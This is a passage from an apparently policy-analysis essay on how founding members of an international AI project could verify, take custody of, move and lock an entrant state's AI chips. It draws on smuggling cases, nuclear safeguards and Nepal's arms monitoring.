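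| Years after the handover | Chips needed if efficiency doubles yearly | Chips needed if efficiency triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,900 | 7,900 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 2,600 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 880 |
| 3 | 990 | 290 |

A small cluster may not get the full benefit of these gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, one technique saves about a tenth of the computation in a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. This weakens the threefold estimate, though perhaps not by much over three years, because the hidden run would still be at a scale where developers already know how to train good models. By then it would have shrunk to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the 4 × 10²⁴ that Scher and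 colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model released in January 2025.

How much the falling number matters depends on what the founding members fear. If they fear a particular capability, such as helping to design a biological weapon, a fixed hidden stock becomes more dangerous every year, but if they fear a rival that keeps up with the joint project, the stock becomes less dangerous, because the project can use the same algorithms on a growing number of chips. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You, suggests how fast the project might grow. If its computing power grew at that rate, a hidden cluster that began with a tenth as much would have less than a six-hundredth as much after three years.

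### Checking what the entrant declares

The founding members could track chips much as nuclear inspectors track uranium, by adding up what the entrant has acquired, subtracting what it can account for, and investigating the difference. Suppose suppliers' records show deliveries of 115,000 H100-equivalents. The entrant hands over 100,000, proves that it scrapped 3,000, and declares another 5,000 in hospitals and universities. It still has to explain the other 7,000, which are nearly enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations within a year.

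*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends tracking chips through the supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. These may be hard to detect, and developers are learning to spread a single training run across several data centres. The paper suggests that groups of about 5,000 chips in different places could carry out a large run together. The supply chain is easier to monitor because it involves so few companies.

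A registry of serial numbers lets inspectors catch an entrant that declares the same chip twice or reports a chip as scrapped while running it elsewhere, but it doesn't help them find a chip that was never registered. Future chips might also prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its answers. Existing chips would need an extra processor to answer the signals.

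**Manufacturers' records.** Astral Codex Ten describes how Plan A would trace chips outside the giant data centres using the customer records of Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of Nvidia's chips. The entrant has no control over these records, so they are a good test of its honesty. But they identify only the first buyer, who may have resold the chips or moved them to another country.

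Customs records can reveal some of the chip movements that manufacturers miss. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz, an analyst at Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price used earlier, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 H100s. But customs data give only values and broad categories of goods, so they can't show how many of the servers contained AI chips. They also miss any shipment that both countries record as something else.

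**Memory and packaging.** An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which a packaging plant joins to the processor. An H100 has five. If memory makers delivered 550,000 stacks for an entrant's chips and the entrant declared 100,000 chips with five stacks each, the remaining 50,000 stacks would be enough for another 10,000 chips. Faulty parts might explain some of the surplus, but if 5 percent of the delivered stacks were wasted, there would still be enough left for 4,500 chips. Comparing memory deliveries with declared chips is most useful when the chips are made inside the entrant's territory with imported memory, because there is no foreign chip seller to ask. The comparison misses chips built from old stockpiles of memory or from memory the entrant makes itself.

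**Power use.** Ten thousand H100s need roughly 15 megawatts, as much as 12,500 households. A new load of that size should stand out in an electricity company's records, though the newest chips need about half as much power for the same work. The load would stand out much less at an aluminium smelter, which can use hundreds of megawatts, or if the entrant divided the chips among ten sites. Sites with their own generators would not appear in the records.

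Power data is more useful for exposing false paperwork. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, and all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred. Anyone who compared the order with the local power supply would have had reason to ask where the servers were going.

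Satellite images can show new buildings, substations and large cooling systems, but not chips inside a converted factory or underground. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, treats satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

Inspectors on site can count the chips, read their serial numbers and install cameras to make sure none leave. This works well at declared data centres, but at undeclared ones it works only if somebody suspects the place. Scher and colleagues therefore include challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand access to a suspected site. An entrant as open as Libya was in 2004 would make this much easier, but one that kept inspectors waiting for two weeks could empty a small site before they arrived.

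**Whistleblowers and interviews.** Baker and colleagues consider whistleblowing and interviews among the methods closest to being ready, since they need no new technology and have precedents. Their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each person had a 2 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others, a team of 50 would have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one whistleblower, and a team of ten would have an 18 percent chance. The real chances are probably lower because a government would pick the people it trusted most. Interviews might expose inconsistent stories, but some people lie well enough to avoid detection.

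Intelligence agencies can look for hidden chips without the entrant's permission, by intercepting messages or recruiting informants. Baker and colleagues note that third parties find such evidence hard to verify. A founding member might know about a hidden site but be unable to persuade the others without revealing its intelligence source.

Each of these methods has a large gap, but the gaps differ. An entrant that bought 10,000 chips through a front company might fool the manufacturer, but it would still need a building, 15 megawatts of power and a few dozen engineers, which other methods might detect. The founding members should worry most about small clusters, which can evade several checks at once. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to the use of thousands of chips for months, which seems about right on the day of the handover. That limit would be too coarse two years later if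 efficiency tripled each year, since 880 chips would then be enough. Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100-equivalents would stay useful for longer but require far more intrusive searches.

### What smuggling reveals about missing chips

The best evidence on how well these checks work comes from the export controls the US has used since 2022 to try to keep advanced chips out of China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket". Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so, because evidence of smuggling could lead to tighter rules on its sales. But Grunewald's figure is also an estimate, and it combines legal rentals with illegal imports.

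The Megaspeed case is more useful for assessing custody than the national total. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, reportedly imported at least 136,000 of them between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of the chips but not the other 50,000, or 37 percent. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

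Even if every chip was where it should have been, the audit is a warning that founding members could find a large gap when they count an entrant's chips. Nvidia made the chips, knew the customer and was acting at the US government's request, but its audit still began with a gap of 50,000 chips. Founding members who found such a gap would have to decide whether to accuse the entrant or wait for a second count. Since 50,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 58 days, the run might be over before the second count was finished.

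Other estimates are larger. Grunewald cites a report that one intermediary helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China, worth at least $7.5 billion, though some of these may be Megaspeed's. A hidden stock of 10,000 chips would be about 4 percent of that. So even if Nvidia is right that smuggling hardly affects the overall market, it could easily supply a secret programme.

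Investigators have traced some of the routes without China's help. In *Covert Compute*, a report by the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings to identify three routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Founding members could do similar work before accepting an entrant's declaration. It would give them awkward questions to ask the entrant, but probably not a reliable count of its chips.

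An honest government may not know about all the smuggled chips in its country. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites, the AI developer Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which bought them from a firm owned by an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the documents. Companies with such hardware have a strong incentive to keep it out of a national register, especially if the register goes to the country whose export rules they broke. An amnesty for owners who come forward before the handover would probably bring in more chips than threatening punishment. It would also help the founding members tell honest omissions from deliberate ones.

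### States that make their own chips

When an entrant buys all its chips abroad, foreign companies hold most of the records needed to check its declaration, whereas a state with its own chip industry holds those records itself.

China is the main example. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that Chinese companies had 41 percent of the country's market for AI servers in 2025. Nvidia's share was 55 percent, down from about 95 percent in 2022. One American company's records would therefore have covered nearly all of the market in 2022 but just over half of it in 2025.

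The founding members could not work out from market share alone how much computing power the domestic chips provide, because Chinese and American chips differ in speed. They would need to know how many silicon wafers each factory processed, how many working chips it got from each wafer, and how many of those went into finished servers. Small errors would matter. If a country made 500,000 H100-equivalents a year and inspectors could estimate its output only to within 5 percent, they could be off by 25,000 chips a year in either direction, enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days.

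Inspectors inside the factories could narrow the range by counting chips as they were made, before anyone could divert them. This is more promising than searching the country for chips afterwards, because chip factories are few, enormous and hard to build in secret. But the entrant would have to let foreigners into some of its most closely guarded plants, and the count would miss chips made before the inspectors arrived, when a state planning to cheat would have set its chips aside.

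The founding members might therefore ask more of an entrant with its own chip industry than of one that imports all its chips. They could insist on factory records going back several years, or delay sharing their most useful research until inspectors had monitored a full year of chip production.

### How quickly an entrant could buy its chips back

A complete and honest handover would mean little if the entrant could buy replacement chips the next day. The cost would not stop a rich entrant. Replacing the 100,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier example would cost about $3.1 billion, and You reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

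Supply is a tighter limit, as two cases in Grunewald's account suggest. Megaspeed's 136,000 chips over nearly three years average about 3,900 a month. Grunewald also estimates that about 40,000 Nvidia H200s, each roughly equal to one H100 in speed, entered mainland China in the roughly eleven months after the United States began to allow their sale in December 2025. That is about 3,600 a month. At either rate, the entrant would need more than two years to replace all 100,000 chips but less than three months to acquire 10,000. The time needed to acquire 10,000 matters more for security, and newer hardware could shorten it, because 4,000 of Nvidia's GB200s provide about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

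A limit on purchases should therefore count H100-equivalents rather than chips. It should also cover every buyer in the country, since a secret programme could buy through companies and universities, and it should include chips made domestically.

A fixed yearly allowance would not work for long. Suppose the entrant could buy 1,000 H100-equivalents a year without monitoring, and efficiency tripled yearly. After one year, the entrant would have 1,000 but would need 2,600 to train a model that took 10²⁶ operations on the day of the handover. After two years, it would have 2,000 and need only 880. The allowance would have to shrink each year while the country's legitimate need for computing power grew.

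Limiting where new chips go would be more practical. The entrant could buy the chips its economy needed if suppliers delivered them straight to custody or to sites where inspectors could count them. It could replace a broken chip once inspectors had seen the old one destroyed. Only very small purchases, like the 16 H100-equivalents in Scher and colleagues' draft, would be exempt. Nobody seems to have proposed this for an entrant to a joint project, but it combines the registries in the published plans with ordinary export licensing.

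Export licensing has not always worked well. Mills reports that the US Commerce Department approved sales of H200s to a Chinese firm with an apparently vacant Beijing office and owners linked to a fund on the department's own blacklist. In most of the smuggling cases Grunewald describes, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any clear use for. Suppliers could prevent much of this by shipping only after a buyer shows them a finished data centre and a contract for enough power to run it.

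The rule would also depend on any government outside the joint project that was home to major suppliers. Even the policy of the United States, where Nvidia is based, is uncertain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes US technology controls as at a crossroads between bargaining with China and strict enforcement. Founding members that relied on American export rules would need a commitment that could survive a change in US policy.

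The entrant may refuse permanent limits. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it in second place permanently, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. An entrant would more easily accept a limit that applied to every member, or one that expired after some years of good conduct. Threats might also get it to sign, but the founding members would then learn less about the entrant's good faith from the handover, because a deceptive state under enough pressure would also give up its chips.

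### What partial custody can still do

Custody of 100,000 chips may seem pointless if another 10,000 hidden chips are enough to train a frontier model, and if the number needed is falling. A commenter in the backslashN discussion makes a similar point about AI 2040's *Plan A*, which would make all AI research public. They think Anthropic's disclosure makes covert projects easier than the plan assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

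Custody would still make cheating slower. The entrant could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days with 100,000 chips in its own data centres, but would need 290 days with 10,000. If inspectors, informants and intelligence agencies together had a 5 percent chance each month of discovering the project, the chance of discovering it before the run ended would rise from about 5 percent to 39 percent. The founding members would also have more time to respond.

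Requiring all large clusters to be in custody would also make violations easier to prove. A government that keeps its chips can disguise a forbidden run as ordinary commercial work in a known data centre, and inspectors would have to find out what the chips were computing. Under the custody rule, finding 5,000 chips anywhere else would prove a violation. An entrant that hid chips would have to pay for front companies, secret buildings and staff who kept quiet, each of which the other members could discover.

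The slowdown also affects work before and after a training run. Developers test many ideas on smaller runs before committing to a large one. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45. If a secret programme kept all its researchers but only a tenth of its computing power, it would progress at about 35 percent of its former speed. If it also cut its researchers to a tenth to protect the secret, its speed would fall to 10 percent. The exponents are rough, but in any model of this kind researchers need chips to find out which ideas work.

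After training a model, a hidden programme would need chips to run it. A hidden cluster could serve a small group of officials or weapons designers but not a national economy, and its chips could not train the next model while running the current one. A state would therefore gain little commercial advantage from cheating. Partial custody protects much less well against a state that wants one dangerous capability, because that might take only a single successful training run and a few hundred chips to use the result.

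The benefit from slower experiments also depends on what the joint project shares. A member that receives the project's best algorithms doesn't have to discover them, so its shortage of research chips would hardly matter, and it could save its hidden cluster for the final training run. The founding members could hold back the methods that save the most computing power until they had accounted for nearly all of the entrant's chips. But an honest entrant would then have to give up its chips while still waiting for much of what it joined to get.

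## Forms of custody: who owns, holds and unlocks the chips

An entrant that puts its chips in custody may give up legal ownership, physical possession, the ability to switch the chips on, or any combination of these. Kazakhstan and Libya gave up ownership, possession and use of their nuclear material all at once when it left the country. An agreement on chips could assign each of the three to a different party, which would better protect the entrant if the deal went wrong.

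The owner bears the loss if a chip breaks, gets the money if someone sells it, and can sue for its return. Legal title would be of little use during a seizure but could matter a great deal in a later claim for compensation. Some AI chips belong to companies that have borrowed against them, so a change of owner might also need the lenders' consent. Leaving ownership unchanged will usually be simpler.

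Possession means controlling the building where the chips are. Whoever possesses ordinary chips can also use them, since a chip will run for anyone who supplies electricity, cooling and software. Hardware locks are meant to prevent the party holding a chip from running it without permission from others.

The table compares four designs for a stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents, assuming the entrant or its companies remain the owners. The times are rough inferences because no published plan gives them.

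| Design | Who holds the chips | Who can switch them on | Who could defect, and how fast | When the others would know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed at home | The entrant, while the custodian watches | The entrant, by breaking the seals | The entrant, within days | Within minutes, if the alarms work |
| Stored idle abroad | The custodian, on the host state's territory | Nobody, until someone installs them | The host state, within weeks or months | At once after an open seizure, but only at the next test after a quiet theft |
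| Installed at a jointly run site | The custodian | The joint operators | The host state, within hours or days, or a corrupt operator at any time | At once after a seizure, but perhaps never after secret misuse |
| Locked at home | The entrant | The entrant, with permission from enough key-holders | The entrant, until its permission expires or for as long as it can defeat the locks. Key-holders could also stop the chips by refusing permission | At the first missed renewal, but perhaps never if the entrant defeats the locks |

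Published AI proposals cover jointly run sites and hardware locks, at least in outline. The ideas of sealing idle equipment at home or storing it abroad come from peace agreements and nuclear practice, and applying them to an entrant's chips is an inference.

### Sealed at home

The quickest design to set up leaves the chips where they are. The custodian's staff switch off the racks, seal them and install cameras and alarms. The entrant can still break the seals, but it can't do so secretly.

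Nepal used an arrangement like this for guns after a ten-year civil war between Maoist rebels and the government. The *Agreement on the Monitoring of Arms and Armies* (PA-X, 2006) required the Maoists to store their weapons in containers at seven main camps. The UN would supply one lock for each container, and the Maoist commander of the camp would keep the key. The UN would also provide a camera that watched the containers day and night, a device on each door that recorded when it opened, and an alarm that sounded in both the UN's office and the commander's. UN monitors could make random inspections without warning. The national army had to lock up an equal number of its own weapons under similar monitoring.

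Early in the process, the head of the UN mission reported that monitors had registered 3,428 weapons but had installed the full set of cameras and alarms at only one of the seven camps (Ian Martin, 2007, *Statement of Ian Martin, Special Representative of the United Nations Secretary-General*). At the others, UN staff lived close to the containers and watched them.

Martin also said the UN would never be able to say whether these were all the weapons the Maoists had. The army had listed 3,430 weapons that it said the Maoists had taken from state forces, and the types on the list closely matched those in the camps. But the Maoists had registered some AK-47s, which the state forces did not stock, so the list could not have covered all their weapons. UN News' *UN in Nepal concerned at reports that Maoists retain arms* describes reports of guns and fighters outside the camps, which Maoist leaders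 denied.

The containers still gave the parties much of what they needed. The other parties had linked the Maoists' entry into government to progress on weapons, and on 1 April 2007 the Maoists took 5 of the 22 cabinet posts, according to the United Nations (2007). The final count was 3,475 Maoist weapons. The army stored 2,855, as UN News' *Completing registration of Nepal Army weapons, UN ends first phase of process* reports. The army seems to have matched only the Maoist weapons that were in the containers, which would explain the gap. Martin had counted 524 guns that the Maoists kept for guarding the camps, and Peace Accords Matrix's *Disarmament* counts another 96 kept to protect their leaders. Subtracting both from 3,475 leaves exactly 2,855.

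The arrangement lasted about five years. The Hindu reports that the Maoist commanders gave their keys to an all-party committee in 2011 and that the army took over the camps and more than 3,000 stored weapons in April 2012. Rifles can still work after that long in a container, but on the depreciation schedule used earlier, an entrant's chips would be worth nothing by then.

Sealed chips would give more warning than sealed guns, because a rebel can fire a rifle as soon as the container is open. An entrant that broke the seals would first have to restore power and cooling and get the machines working together again. A run of 10²⁶ operations would then take 29 days, so the founding members would have about a month to respond, though they might be unable to stop the run without using force.

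The army's matching deposit is also worth copying. It is an example of the reciprocal commitment Williamson recommends, and it made it easier for the Maoists to present the arrangement as something other than surrender. Founding members could likewise seal some of their own chips until they admitted the entrant.

### Stored abroad

An entrant cannot reach chips held in a foreign warehouse, so it has to worry about whoever guards them. The nuclear powers faced the same problem in 1953, when President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that they contribute uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) to a new international agency. The agency would store and protect the material and put it to peaceful use. Eisenhower hoped this would begin to shrink the stocks available for weapons, and said that scientists could make the store "essentially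 immune to surprise seizure".

Equal contributions would have been a smaller sacrifice for the United States than for the Soviet Union. Eisenhower wrote in his diary two days later that the United States could give two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. The Soviet Union objected that both countries could go on making weapons with the material they kept. Matching deposits of chips could have the same flaw, since founding members with millions of chips would lose little by depositing 100,000.

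The resulting agency, the IAEA, was founded in 1957. Article IX of its statute lets members make fissile material available to the agency and store it either at home or, if the agency agrees, in the agency's depots. The agency must protect the material it holds against theft, sabotage and forcible seizure, and must avoid concentrating large amounts in any one country or region. But the large transfer out of weapons stocks never happened, and governments mostly supplied nuclear material directly to one another.

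Article XII.A.5 is closer to compute escrow, because a country can have to give up possession of material without losing its claim to it. The article covers plutonium and other fissile material that a country recovers from used reactor fuel in projects under the agency's safeguards. To prevent stockpiling, the agency may require the country to deposit whatever it doesn't need for permitted uses. If the country later asks for the material for such a use, the agency must return it promptly.

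This clause has also never been put into practice. Experts convened by the IAEA worked from 1978 to 1982 on plans for a plutonium store based on it, but failed to agree, partly because they disputed the conditions for releasing the plutonium. Deciding what counts as surplus would also be hard with chips, because while a country can estimate how much fuel its reactors need, its companies can nearly always find a use for more computing power.

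The IAEA eventually got its own store, a bank of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba plant in Kazakhstan, where American visitors had found weapons-grade uranium behind a padlock in 1994. The bank holds 90 tonnes for countries to buy if exceptional circumstances cut off their normal supply of reactor fuel. The IAEA owns and controls the uranium, while Kazakh authorities are responsible for its safety and security.

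The host agreement, published in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016), sets out this division in detail. Kazakhstan may not search, requisition or confiscate the uranium. Its officials generally need the IAEA director general's consent to enter the store. Regulators, the plant's operator and emergency crews don't need consent, but the operator must record their visits. The IAEA may add its own locks, seals and monitoring equipment, and it pays one euro a year for storage. Three arbitrators settle disputes. If Kazakhstan breaks the agreement and the bank has to leave the country as a result, Kazakhstan pays for the move.

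An agreement on stored chips could copy most of these terms. But the bank shows only that an international body can own valuable material while another state guards it. The IAEA bought the uranium from commercial suppliers, so no distrusted state had to give anything up. Kazakhstan has little reason to seize the uranium, because it is too weakly enriched for a bomb and the country is already a major uranium producer. The host of an entrant's chips, however, would be guarding $3.1 billion of hardware that it could use or sell.

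A host state that seized idle chips would still need somewhere to run them, which might take months to arrange. Quiet theft may be the greater risk, because a dishonest guard could replace working chips with broken ones and nobody would notice until someone switched them on. The custodian should therefore test a random sample every few months, with the entrant's technicians present.

### Installed at a jointly run site

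Storing chips idle wastes them. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a "neutral data center", run by an international institution or a third state, that could hold working chips. Two rival states would monitor it, and in normal operation nothing would enter or leave without their agreement. It would mainly check AI models for compliance, but it could also train and run them.

Such a site could also serve as a commitment, like the escrow idea in *Demonstrating Restraint*, because a state that left the agreement could not keep all its chips. The report covers this point in only a few sentences and doesn't apply it to joining a joint project.

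A jointly run site is the most tempting target of the four, because whoever seizes it gets a working data centre. The owners could guard the building themselves, as states guard their embassies, but the host state could still take it by force. Each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device in the building that can store data. That would protect secrets, but it would also let the founding members destroy the entrant's property during a dispute. A right to erase data without damaging the chips would be safer for the entrant.

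Secret misuse would be harder to notice than a seizure. If a corrupt operator diverted 1 percent of the 100,000 chips for a year, those 1,000 chips would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations at 40 percent utilisation, which is more than the threshold that Anthropic recommends for regulators. Staff from both sides would need to approve and log every large job, and the entrant would need some way to run its own work without showing it to those staff.

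*Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that construction of such a site could begin immediately, but warns that some of its security problems have no publicly known solution. Before connecting the entrant's chips to anything valuable, the founding members would have to decide which of those problems they could accept.

### Moving the chips

No published plan explains how to move a nation's AI chips into foreign custody. The procedure below is an inference from how engineers move servers and how inspectors handle nuclear material.

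1. **Inventory.** Technicians from both sides read every serial number and compare the list with the manufacturer's records. If the chips are H100s in servers of eight, there are 12,500 servers. Ten pairs of technicians who spent five minutes on each would finish in about 13 working days.
2. **Tagging.** Inspectors put a numbered, tamper-evident seal on each server and photograph it, so that nobody can later remove a chip without leaving a trace.
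3. **Shutdown and data erasure.** The owner moves essential work elsewhere, copies the data it wants to keep and switches the machines off. The chips' main memory loses its contents without power, but the servers' storage drives do not. The owner can simply keep the drives and let the custodian fit new ones. Both sides then reinstall the firmware, the permanent low-level software, in case either fears hidden code.
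4. **Packing.** Workers drain any liquid coolant and pack the machines in crates that record shocks. Both sides seal the crates.
5. **Escorted transport.** Staff from both sides travel with the cargo, and trackers report its position. Each handover gets two signatures, which preserves the chain of custody.
6. **Testing on arrival.** The receiving team checks the seals and serial numbers, then runs a standard workload on every chip. If 1 percent fail, the entrant has lost 1,000 H100-equivalents, so the two sides should agree beforehand on who pays.
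7. **Installation or sealing.** The custodian connects the chips or locks them away, and both sides sign the final count.

The uranium bank followed a simple version of the same routine. According to the IAEA, staff weighed the arriving cylinders, checked them for contamination and signed a protocol to complete the delivery. Testing chips takes more equipment than confirming the amount of uranium by weight, because a technician has to power up a chip to find out whether it works.

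### Why a new data centre may have to come first

The rack is the natural unit for moving newer chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a widely used recent model, holds 72 chips, weighs about 1.36 tonnes and draws about 120 kilowatts. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, 100,000 H100-equivalents would fill 556 racks weighing about 760 tonnes. Moving them at a dozen racks per truck would take 47 truckloads, each worth tens of millions of dollars. H100 servers with the same computing power would weigh about 1,600 tonnes.

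Almost any secure warehouse could store the racks, but very few buildings could run them. The racks and their cooling would need about 80 megawatts in total, as estimated earlier. Engineers designed many older data centres for fan-cooled racks that draw 10 or 20 kilowatts, whereas a GB200 rack needs liquid cooling. If water carried away all its heat and warmed by 10°C, each rack would need almost three litres a second. The floor also has to bear about two tonnes per square metre under each rack.

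The destination would therefore need a large grid connection, pipes and pumps before the first chips arrived. Converting an existing building can save time. xAI got the first 100,000 chips of its Colossus system running in 122 days, in a former factory in Memphis. An international site would probably take longer, because the parties would also have to agree on its location, guards and legal status. The IAEA's uranium bank received its first delivery nearly nine years after the agency's board approved the project. The IAEA had to arrange a new storage building, changes to Kazakh law and transit agreements with China and Russia.

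If the entrant shipped its chips at the start of an 18-month construction project, they would lose about $930 million in value before anyone used them, and the entrant would miss about $2.9 billion in revenue. It should keep the chips working at home, under monitoring, until the new site can take them. Moving them in batches would then limit how many were out of use at any time.

### Locked at home

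Hardware locks would avoid most of this disruption, because the chips could keep working in the entrant's own data centres. The most developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure containing an AI chip and a second processor, the "guarantee processor". This processor sits between the chip and the outside world, where it can read and encrypt the data and instructions that pass in and out. It can also produce signed evidence of what the chip has done and enforce rules about what the chip may do.

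The most useful custody rule would require an operating licence, a signed digital message that lets the chip run for a limited time, after which it stops unless the licence is renewed. *Verification for International AI Governance* explains that an owner can be prevented from collecting licences in advance if each renewal depends on a fresh challenge that only that chip's secret key can answer. A late renewal could prompt an inspection but would not prove cheating, since AI chips often break down.

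The longer a licence lasts, the more computation an entrant could do after relations collapsed. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a day and 2.4 × 10²⁵ in a week. To prevent a new run of 10²⁵ operations, the founding members would need licences that last less than three days. But short licences make the entrant's hospitals and companies depend on the licensing system working almost without interruption.

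Choosing who issues the licences is a political decision. If the entrant controls licensing and the founding members only observe, the entrant can leave the agreement with all its chips running. If the founding members control licensing, they can shut down part of the entrant's economy. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests dividing control cryptographically, so that several parties must approve each licence.

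Requiring everyone's approval would be fragile. Suppose five key holders each have an independent 2 percent chance of losing their key in a given year. If all five must approve, there is a 9.6 percent chance that a lost key will block new licences. If any three are enough, the chance of a block falls below one in 10,000. The entrant could hold two keys, the founding members two, and a neutral custodian the fifth. Neither side could then unlock or block the chips without the custodian's help.

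A licence might also limit how fast the chips run, an idea that *Verification for International AI Governance* calls "very hypothetical". This would let the key-holders impose small penalties, such as cutting the entrant's computing power by 10 percent during a dispute and restoring it afterwards. With a simple on-off lock, they could impose only a crippling penalty or none.

**Trust in the maker.** Both sides would worry about who built the lock. The founding members would fear that the entrant could open it, and the entrant would fear that the maker had added a secret off switch. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a similar problem with nuclear weapons. When the United States considered sharing technology to help Pakistan secure its arsenal, Pakistan feared that the devices might let Washington stop it from using its own weapons. Nobody found a way to resolve that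 concern. Similar fears have already arisen over AI chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that there were any.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses several ways to build trust. States could review an existing design together or create a new one, with each side having to justify every choice. If they trusted each other too little for that, two rival blocs could each make a guarantee processor to the same specification. Every device would contain both processors, and the device would lock itself if their outputs differed. One bloc's enclosure could also go inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price, which they think would be bearable.

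A safe design does not help if someone alters the chips during manufacture. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors from each bloc watch the factories and that laboratories take apart a random sample of perhaps one device in a thousand. At that rate, the laboratories would have a 63 percent chance of sampling at least one altered device if there were 1,000, but only about a 10 percent chance if there were 100. An attacker who wanted to steal a model might need only one altered device. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing scans of random chips with a published design, which would also let outside experts look for problems.

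**Maturity.** FlexHEG was still a proposal in these 2025 reports, but some of its parts already exist. Companies sell security processors and tamper-resistant hardware, and the US government has a standard, FIPS 140-3, for certifying similar devices. But Aarne and Petrie warn that commercial products often lack the security that rival states would need. They also think that, at least initially, the enclosure could not be considered perfectly tamper-proof against someone with unrestricted access to it. An entrant that kept its chips at home would have that access, and its intelligence services could help it tamper with them.

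Locks would therefore not remove the need for inspectors. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors check random devices for damage, ask the owner to explain any time a device was switched off, and watch the racks with cameras. The entrant would have to accept many of the intrusions of sealing, but it could still use its chips.

The chips an entrant already owns are a further problem because they were made without these locks. Aarne and Petrie hope that owners could send some of them back for refitting. A lock around a whole rack would be easier to add, but *Verification for International AI Governance* warns that owners might easily get around it by rearranging the hardware inside.

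A country that joined before the locks were ready would have to rely on the other designs. It could keep its chips running under monitoring while the founding members built a joint site, then move them there in batches. The custodian would need to seal each batch only for the days between shutdown and departure. When those chips wore out, their replacements could have locks built in at the factory, and the country might be able to keep them on its own territory.

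## Using the chips while they are in custody

Chips in custody can sit idle or keep running. Idle chips are easy to check because the custodian only has to count them, inspect the seals and read the electricity meter. Chips can't compute without power, and even one rack running in secret would show on the meter of a hall that should need little more than lighting. But idle chips earn nothing while they age, which could cost the owner of 100,000 H100-equivalents up to $1.9 billion a year, based on the earlier estimate.

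Using the chips can recover some of that loss, but somebody then has to find out what they are computing. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, power use alone would probably not reveal a forbidden training run if a capable state were trying to disguise it. Leaving the chips idle therefore suits short periods, such as transport or the investigation of an alleged breach. If custody is to last for years, both sides have good reason to use the chips at a jointly run site.

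### Three ways to use them

The chips could help train the joint project's own models. The project's staff would choose every job, so the founding members would have little to fear from secret training by the entrant. *Verification for International AI Governance* rates pooled resources as already highly verifiable, because a shared institution normally gives its members enough information to see that nobody is misusing them. One precedent it cites is the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries placed industries vital to war under a common authority in the 1950s. However, joint training does not serve the entrant's hospitals and companies, and it puts the project's most valuable secrets on hardware that the entrant supplied.

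A second use is to let those hospitals and companies keep running their AI services on the chips remotely. This benefits the entrant most directly, but the founding members would need to know that the chips were not being used to train a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a physical restriction that would help. The custodian could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. The slow links could carry a model's written answers but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a model together.

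At 40 percent utilisation, a group of 128 H100s working alone could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, so a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take more than six years. Small experiments would still be possible, and better methods of training over slow links would weaken the restriction.

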